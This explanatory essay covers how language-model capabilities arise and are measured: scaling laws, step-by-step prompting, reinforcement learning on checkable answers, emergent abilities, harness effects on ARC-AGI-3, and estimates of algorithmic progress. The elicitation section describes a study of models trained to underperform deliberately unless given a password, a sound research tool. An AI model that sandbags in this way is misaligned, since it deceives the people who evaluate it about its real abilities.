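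The team had also given every model the same warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. On a small compute budget, the warm-up took up much of the run, which favoured very small models because they could train for more steps. The best model size therefore looked too small at low budgets and seemed to grow too steeply as budgets increased. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the 2020 and 2022 rules are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge only at larger scales. The error therefore did little harm until developers extrapolated the 2020 rule beyond that range.

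The correction needed correcting too. Hoffmann's team had blamed the way the learning rate fell later in training, but in 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues found that this was not essential. Hoffmann's team had also fitted their results to the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *E* is the error that no amount of size or data removes. If a developer minimises *L* for a fixed value of 6*ND*, the best *N* grows as *C* to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*). The published values, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, give an exponent of 0.45, which disagrees with the team's other two methods. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and got about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives 0.51 and removes the disagreement.

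People often turn the Chinchilla result into a recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter. The recipe is prescriptive knowledge, and how good it is depends on the goal. It gives the lowest error for a given training budget, but a company with many users also wants a model that is cheap to run. In 2024 Meta trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Meta was minimising a different cost, so its choice is consistent with the Chinchilla result.

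### Learning from the prompt, and thinking step by step

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token. Its researchers then gave it prompts with a few solved examples, such as English words followed by their French translations, and an unsolved one at the end. The model often completed the last one correctly, although nobody had adjusted its parameters for the task. The researchers called this in-context learning.

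GPT-2 would produce a rough summary if somebody typed "TL;DR:" after an article, and OpenAI's researchers expected a larger model to do more of this. But they had to test GPT-3 to find out what it could do. With examples in the prompt, it got two-digit additions right every time and three-digit additions about 80 per cent of the time. To check whether it had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17.

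Step-by-step prompting came next, in January 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put worked solutions in the prompt instead of bare answers. This raised the score of Google's largest language model, PaLM, from 18 to 57 per cent on a set of school maths problems. A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues left out the examples and added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. The score of an OpenAI model that had also been trained to follow instructions rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems. The wording mattered, as the model scored only 15.5 per cent when the added phrase was "Abrakadabra!"

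Players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, had already reported in 2020 that the model did sums better if a character in the story explained each step. A prompt of this kind is a small invention, since it is a method for getting a result. Kojima's team discovered that a model somebody else had already trained could solve most of these problems. The ability existed before the prompt, in the sense that the prompt did not change the model's parameters.

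### Reasoning trained on checkable answers

Developers then built the discovery into training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but published few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a similar model, R1, and an experimental version called R1-Zero.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. For R1-Zero the rewards came from simple checks, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matched the known one. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the program compares every answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

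advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that 4 answers out of 16 are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

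The reward and training procedure for R1-Zero were inventions, which DeepSeek's researchers used to make a model that was better at maths. Its score on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The researchers had not specified how it should reason, but during training its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly stopped to check its work and try another approach.

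Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that part of this apparent discovery was already in the model DeepSeek started from, which wrote such self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. They also found that DeepSeek's training formula penalised long wrong answers less per token than short ones, which made wrong answers longer whether or not the reasoning improved.

Researchers still disagree over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds. A model that succeeds on only 2 per cent of attempts at a problem has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.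 A team at Nvidia trained a model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original model never solved in any number of attempts they tried. The two results are compatible if short training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and long training adds new ones.

The dispute is partly about what to call a capability. A student who gets one proof in 50 right, and cannot tell which one, is of little use alone but would be useful with a program that checks the proofs. Whether a similar AI model can be called capable of proving theorems therefore depends on whether the checker counts as part of the system.

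### Why developers have to test what they have trained

An engineer designs a bridge to carry a particular load, whereas someone training a language model has a computer search for parameters that reduce a measure of error in predicting text. That measure does not specify translation or addition, but the training text contains examples of both, so a network that can translate and add will predict the text better. This explains why useful abilities develop, but it is too general to predict which ones a particular model will have.

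As a result, researchers may have to discover even a model's operational principle, which is how its parts work together to achieve a function. Cayley chose the principle of the aeroplane before anyone built one, but nobody chose how GPT-3 would learn from examples. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found part of the answer in small Transformers, in components they called induction heads. If "Walter" was followed by "Vincenti" earlier in a text, an induction head uses that earlier passage to make "Vincenti" more likely after the next "Walter". Their evidence was strong for the smallest networks and more indirect for large ones.

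A trained model thus resembles the material in the European Patent Office's example, which was known before somebody found that it withstands mechanical shock. People made the model, but they still have to discover its abilities. These discoveries then suggest new inventions, as when step-by-step prompting led to training on long reasoning. Developers can now also aim for a particular capability, much as an aircraft designer aims for a particular range, because reinforcement learning lets them choose which tasks to reward. But they cannot calculate in advance how much the capability will improve or what else the training will change.

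### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Developers have more to discover when they can't predict a large model's abilities from smaller models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues argued that they often can't. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply. One example was arithmetic, where a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right only about half the time and three-digit additions less than a tenth of the time, far below the full model.

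Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. If an answer has *L* digits, and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^*L*. For ten digits, steady progress on each digit looks like a sudden leap:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
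|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model preferred the right option. When nearly correct sums received partial credit, GPT-3 models improved smoothly as they got larger. The paper also describes how a deliberately harsh metric produced "emergent" abilities in image networks.

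The reply explains many of the curves, but the jumps still matter. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so exact match is the right metric for many purposes. The reply also suggests how to predict a jump, since researchers can track the probability of each digit in small models. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 in 2023, when it predicted the model's success on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

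Some changes are abrupt on smoother measures too. Induction heads form within a short stretch of training, and as they form, the model's error on text with repeated patterns drops. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general prediction error fell below a threshold, even when they used continuous metrics.

Work from 2025 suggests that chance partly determines whether a model acquires a capability. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small networks that differed only in their random starting points, and found that on some tasks most copies either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. Larger networks succeeded more often. If a failure scores 5 per cent and a success 95, and the chance of success rises from 20 to 60 per cent as the network grows, the average score rises from 23 to 59 per cent. But a company that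 trains one model of each size may see a leap from 5 to 95, or no change. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, also in 2025, reviewed published attempts to extrapolate performance on particular tasks and found that only 39 per cent followed a predictable trend. Small changes in the experiment could alter the trend completely.

The steepest recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games launched in March 2026. Each game gives a model a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that under one standard setup the best verified score rose from 0.51 per cent at launch to 7.78 per cent in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra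 scored 62.7 per cent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

A rise of 55 points in about two months is sudden for anyone planning around it, but it is weaker evidence about scaling because OpenAI changed much more than the model's size between July and September. ARC Prize noticed an all-or-nothing pattern within games, though. Its staff had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people to solve a game, but once a leading model had worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The average score over many such games can still rise gradually if models work out a few more games each time.

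### The same model, thirty points apart

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra training or the software around the model. It is hard to know when to stop, because a failure may come from the model or from the setup. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation on abilities they knew the models had. They trained models to perform badly on a task unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough.

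ARC-AGI-3 is a current example in which nothing was hidden on purpose. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent in November 2026. It did so in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives its score on the standard setup as 70.3 per cent, below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 80.

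The setups differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's staff had looked into this in July because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, though it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they read the model's games and saw it spend a long time on each move and make little progress. The standard software was deleting the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

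OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history instead of losing the start of it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize later adopted a similar setup, which it calls the provider adapter, and now reports results from both setups.

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
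|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent to its harness, the software around a model that manages its tools and memory. The harness explains the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores, but Astra must also have been a much better player than Sol, which reached only 38.3 per cent with its reasoning kept. A forecaster can't simply add the two effects, because the benefit of a good memory depends on what the model does with it. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, ARC Prize found that Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard setup and 98 per cent with the adapter.

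People can reasonably disagree about which setup is fairer. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and thinks that a system with general human-level intelligence should manage with the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI answers that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning kept. OpenAI has the better argument about what a model can do, because the adapter contains no information about any game and preserves only what came from the model's own play.

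The case is less clear when the harness supplies a method. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. In July, it scored about 99 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changes to either model's parameters. But these were the public games, which anyone can study while designing a harness, and the team used Fable to rerun any game on which Opus scored below 80, keeping the better result. Schema's designers also contributed a strategy that the models might not have adopted by themselves. By September, however, ARC Prize had observed GPT-6 Astra writing compact symbolic rules for the games in its own notes, and building planners and game models when it could run code. The next generation of models could thus come up with a method that people had invented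 for the previous one.

### Dating a capability's arrival

A low score shows only that one setup failed to bring out an ability. The capability must therefore have arrived by the date of the first high score, and better elicitation may later show that it arrived earlier. The prompt "Let's think step by step" showed this for arithmetic in 2022, since the model that Kojima's team tested was already in use. If Schema's results on the public games are a fair guide to unseen ones, models were able to learn unfamiliar games efficiently by July 2026, when the best verified score under the standard setup was still below 8 per cent.

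Dating a capability also requires saying what equipment the model had. In September, GPT-6 Astra could play almost all the held-back games at human efficiency if it kept its reasoning between moves, but in November even GPT-6.2 Astra could not do so with only its visible notes. The capability has no single correct date, just as the date when people became able to cross the Atlantic depends on whether they had a ship or an aeroplane.

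Mixing setups can badly distort a trend. A plot of Sol's 7.8 per cent in July and Astra's 99.9 per cent in September shows a rise of 92 points, 37 of which come from changing the software. Using only the standard setup avoids this, but it measures how much better models get at working within that setup and may miss what developers can already do with their own setups.

Abilities that a good setup brings out can also be slow to reach ordinary users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, so it is most useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence. Elicitation can also spread an ability to cheaper models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an openly available model,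 compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system records confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files as it plays. It scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than any single component.

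## Does AI progress come from a few inventions, many small ones or more compute?

A better method and more compute can both improve an AI model. Researchers usually compare the two using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If a model needs 12 units of compute to reach a certain score with an old method and 4 with a new one, the gain is 3. A company that adopts the new method and still uses 12 units gets the result that the old method would have given with 36. This assumes that the gain is the same for large models as for small ones, and much of the disagreement about AI progress is about whether that is true.

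### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They collected about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and recorded each model's size, training data, date and error in predicting standard texts. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula, without the constant *E*:

error = *A*/(*qN*)^*α* + *B*/(*rD*)^*β*,

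where *q* and *r* measure how efficiently developers use the parameters, *N*, and the data, *D*. They assumed that *q* and *r* grow by a constant percentage each year. On this basis, the compute needed for a given error had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

From 2014 to 2023, this rate would give a gain of about 22,000-fold (later papers usually date the figure from 2012). Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive because they had not observed a gain near that size between actual models. They also found that compute had contributed more than methods. Developers' use of compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, and a separate calculation attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets. They estimated that the Transformer gave a 7.2-fold gain, equal to nearly two years of ordinary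 progress, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 45.7.

Two other estimates seem to agree with the rate that Ho's team calculated from prediction errors, but they support it only weakly because one is a guess and the other is based on prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists both. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, which corresponds to a halving time of 6 months. A study of the prices of open models found about threefold a year, which corresponds to 7½ months.

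Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found that the formula can misestimate progress because it treats all developers in a given year as equally good. In fact, some have better methods and may choose how much data to use accordingly. If developers with better methods use less data, the formula underestimates the effect of data and overestimates improvement over time. If they use more data, the errors are reversed. In simulations with a true improvement of 45 per cent a year, the formula gave 93 per cent in a case where better developers used less data and 16.5 per cent in a case where they used more.

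Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. The rate is a yearly improvement divided by *β*, which Ho's team put at about 0.04, but experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. Whitfill therefore suggests, as a first pass, that the estimated rate is about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold, since the ninth root of 22,000 is about 3. However, the two values of *β* could differ for other reasons, and Ho's team attributed theirs to the sizes of the models in their data.

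In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, Ho accepted that the criticism was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, including training after the initial stage of text prediction, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. This range is too wide to show whether methods or compute contributed more.

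### Taking the model apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

Most of the gains were small. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network, and moving it from after each layer's main calculation to before it gave a gain of 1.87. A newer optimiser gave 1.67, a better way of marking word order gave 1.44, and a new formula for the units inside each layer gave 1.17. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

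If the gains were independent, multiplying them would give the total gain. The product was 21.7-fold, including the change from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main word-by-word design before the Transformer. But when the team compared a complete modern Transformer directly with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it.

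The size of this effect depends on how one measures it. The separate gains from four changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.55. Their combined gain was 1.33 when the team compared curves fitted to models of many sizes, but 2.7 when they compared individual training runs. For the whole change from the LSTM, individual runs gave a gain of 5.9, which is even further below 21.7 than the main result. It is therefore safer to conclude that one cannot simply multiply the gains than to rely on any particular correction.

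Even with generous allowances for improvements the team did not test, such as better data, the total for small models was a factor of about 76, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

### Why the Transformer's gain grows

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Changing the four newer components back to their 2017 versions made hardly any difference to how quickly the Transformer improved with compute, so only the change of architecture gave an advantage that grew as the target got harder.

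The reason is that the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. Above a minimum that no model can remove, the LSTM's error fell as *C*^−0.067 and the Transformer's as *C*^−0.093, where *C* is compute. An LSTM that matches a Transformer trained with compute *C* therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), and the gain is

LSTM's compute / Transformer's compute = *k* × *C*^0.39,

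where *k* is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If both exponents were 0.093, the power of *C* would be zero and the advantage would stay the same at every size.

Gundlach's team extended these curves to about 10²² arithmetic operations, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. They included the gain from correcting the 2020 estimate of how to divide compute between model size and data, a gain that also grows with scale. The total gain was 3,360-fold.

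| Source of gain | Factor | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total (from unrounded factors) | 3,360 | 100% |

Logarithms are the natural way to divide a product into shares, because they turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithms of 352 and 3.7 are about 2.55 and 0.57, which together make up 88 per cent of 3.53, the logarithm of 3,360. The remaining factor of 2.6 includes an estimate from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

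The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, improvements the team left out or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

### How far to trust the decomposition

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. The team had to extend the LSTM's curve across about five orders of magnitude in compute, so a small mistake in its slope would become a large one in the total. When they held the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the better division of compute still accounted for most of the gain, but the figure of 3,360 could easily be several times too high or too low.

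A better-tuned LSTM might also change the result. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so the team may have missed settings that would have helped the LSTM, which would overstate the Transformer's advantage. But the team trained both on passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate that advantage, since Ho's team noted that it may be greater on long texts. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

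Data is a more serious omission, since Gundlach's team did not experiment with different datasets. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of what people have called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining the public model recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

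The older collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to choose pages likely to improve a model. Such filtering may help small models more than large ones, because a small model has less room for useless text. Patel and Han also point out that their measure undervalues work on the models. Many design changes stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, so they mainly helped by making more compute usable.

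Neither experiment covers what developers do after the first stage of training, such as the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. The evidence that two changes dominated therefore applies only to progress up to 2023 in predicting text, and cannot show whether the same is true of the larger improvements since then.

### When an invention needs compute to pay off

If a method's gain depends on compute, one cannot cleanly divide progress between invention and scale, just as one cannot divide a rectangle's area between its width and its height. The Transformer's 352-fold gain required both its invention in 2017 and the much larger computers of 2023.

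Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows how much this could change a historical estimate. An earlier version of Gundlach's paper projected a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. If every model had used 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, most of it from the Transformer. The first figure alone might suggest that researchers had kept inventing better methods, when developers had mainly been using one method with more compute.

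The apparent rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers of the same size. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how much the methods of a company that already uses Transformers are improving.

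The assumption that a mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies that found the gain increases with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Their estimates differ, but if either is right, more of the progress depends on scale than the table suggests. The gain from some other methods may shrink as compute grows. Forethought also cites a paper that found filtering data helped at small compute budgets but became harmful at large enough ones.

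Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. DeepSeek's method needs at least one correct answer in each group of 16. A weak model that is right once in a thousand attempts will produce one in only 1.6 per cent of groups, while a stronger model that is right once in ten will do so in 81 per cent. The same invention could therefore look useless with a weak model and excellent with a stronger one, although nobody has measured its gain across a wide range of compute.

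Inventions are harder to recognise when their value depends on scale. Researchers usually test ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, but a small test can miss a method that would be valuable at scale or favour one that stops helping as models grow. Finding out which ideas will keep working is a form of discovery, and sometimes researchers can do it only by paying for larger experiments.

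### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpy innovation

An older dispute is about whether AI progress is lumpy, meaning that a few large advances provide most of the value. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008, and the posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They wanted to know whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. That is more likely if a few insights are enough, because one team could find them first. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are.

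Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised by 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, and then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the team did not become extraordinarily productive even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

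Hanson later extended the argument in Overcoming Bias' *How Different AGI Software*. A single innovation can transform one product but makes much less difference to a nation, whose economy combines the work of many teams. An AI system able to do nearly every kind of mental work would be closer in range to a nation than to a product, so he expected it to come from many teams that shared their advances, with none far ahead.

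Yudkowsky thought that the design of the mind mattered more than accumulated knowledge, since people can do far more than chimpanzees. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he cited as evidence AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used two networks and learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used one network and learned only by playing against itself. It played better than the earlier versions without drawing on centuries of human knowledge about Go, and after three days it was better than any person. Yudkowsky added that a single laboratory had built it with a simple design, without a market of companies to supply specialised parts.

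Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common big advances are, just as one large earthquake is little evidence of the usual size of earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test using citations, whose distribution among papers has nearly the same shape in most fields after adjusting for each field's average. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, he expected its citations to be unusually concentrated. Hanson acknowledged that citations may reflect a paper's rank within its field more than the size of its advance. If so, the test could miss real lumpiness.

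Gundlach's decomposition measures the size of advances more directly, and at first sight it supports Yudkowsky. One change of architecture, to the Transformer, accounts for 72 per cent of the logarithmic gain, while most other changes the team tested had gains of less than 2. The Transformer was also fairly simple, and it made models better at many tasks besides the translation its inventors designed it for.

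The support is weaker than the percentage suggests, because the experiments could only include inventions that people had published and named. A laboratory may make hundreds of small improvements that never appear in a paper. If their effects multiplied, 95 improvements of 2 per cent each would fill the 6.5-fold gap between Gundlach's estimate and Ho's. Choosing and cleaning data also seems to involve many small decisions. Part of the large gain that is credited to the Transformer in this kind of accounting came from smaller inventions that kept big training runs stable.

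The timing does not fully support either side. The Transformer was a single invention, but its advantage grew over several years as developers bought more compute, so an invention credited with a large share of progress did not produce an equally sudden jump in ability. Google invented it but did not gain a lasting monopoly. OpenAI used the design for GPT-3 within three years, much as Hanson would have expected.

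An invention that every company shares can still widen the lead of the company with the most compute, if it makes compute more valuable. On Gundlach's curves, a company with 100 times as much compute as its rival has 27 per cent less removable error if both use LSTMs, but 35 per cent less if both use Transformers.

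## Are AI systems better at inventing than at discovering?

AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, so the pace of progress depends partly on which kinds of research they do well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that AI companies have published. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

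The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its contribution to research, because a model can write the whole program while a scientist decides what to test and what the result means. The share of work that AI does with little supervision is a better measure, but it does not distinguish devising a better method from finding out why the method works. We have to look at particular research tasks to tell the two apart.

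### Finding a method that scores well

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design and interpret experiments when the problem is chosen for them. It includes eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The tasks are secret, but a similar task that was not used is public. In it, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the languages. The pool has nearly 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 56 million tokens, so the program would go through the Zulu text between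 four and five times. The researcher has to find out whether that much repetition helps.

The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same agent under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

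Their measure, the compute multiplier, is like the compute-equivalent gain but compares researchers instead of methods. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and results differed greatly between them. An attempt cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

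Since December 2025 the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores, measured against the experts' and ignoring compute, doubled at a steady rate of once every 14.6 months. Both trends are possible because progress slows during an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 90 per cent of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model that scores 11 per cent higher at every point will match the expert's final score in 20 hours, which gives it a compute multiplier of 2. Fast growth in the multiplier therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are finding much better methods.

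The conditions also suit the models, because every task has a clear score and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The human experts had always seen their scores, so they might also have done worse without them.

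Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions by novelty. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined published techniques, and a few changed the structure of a technique. To be labeled "invented", a solution had to include a structural part that was not already in the literature, and none of the AI or human solutions did. By the usual definition, a new combination of known parts that does a job better is still an invention. The result shows that neither the models nor the experts came up with a radically new method within 40 hours of chip time.

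TasteVal substantially changes the forecast from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might speed up. In the model, improvements in research taste can be enough to make progress self-sustaining, with each doubling of the speed-up arriving sooner than the last. When Jaffe and Sherburn used their own growth rate for taste, progress became self-sustaining in this way in 88 per cent of simulations, up from 51 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

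They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend will continue, that results from one chip apply to the far larger experiments at leading companies, and that models get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at solving them. TasteVal provides no evidence about how well models choose problems, because its designers chose all the problems.

### Proving a stated claim

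In mathematics, AI systems have done much more than combine known methods. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The conjecture concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is essentially as hard as finding the maximum. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

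An earlier result also depended on making something. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows hardly any faster than *n*. Jeannot reports in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) that an OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by constructing a family of counterexamples, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply.

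A theorem is a fact, so proving one is a discovery, even if the prover has to invent a construction along the way. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). If AI systems could invent but not discover, they could not have contributed so much to this proof.

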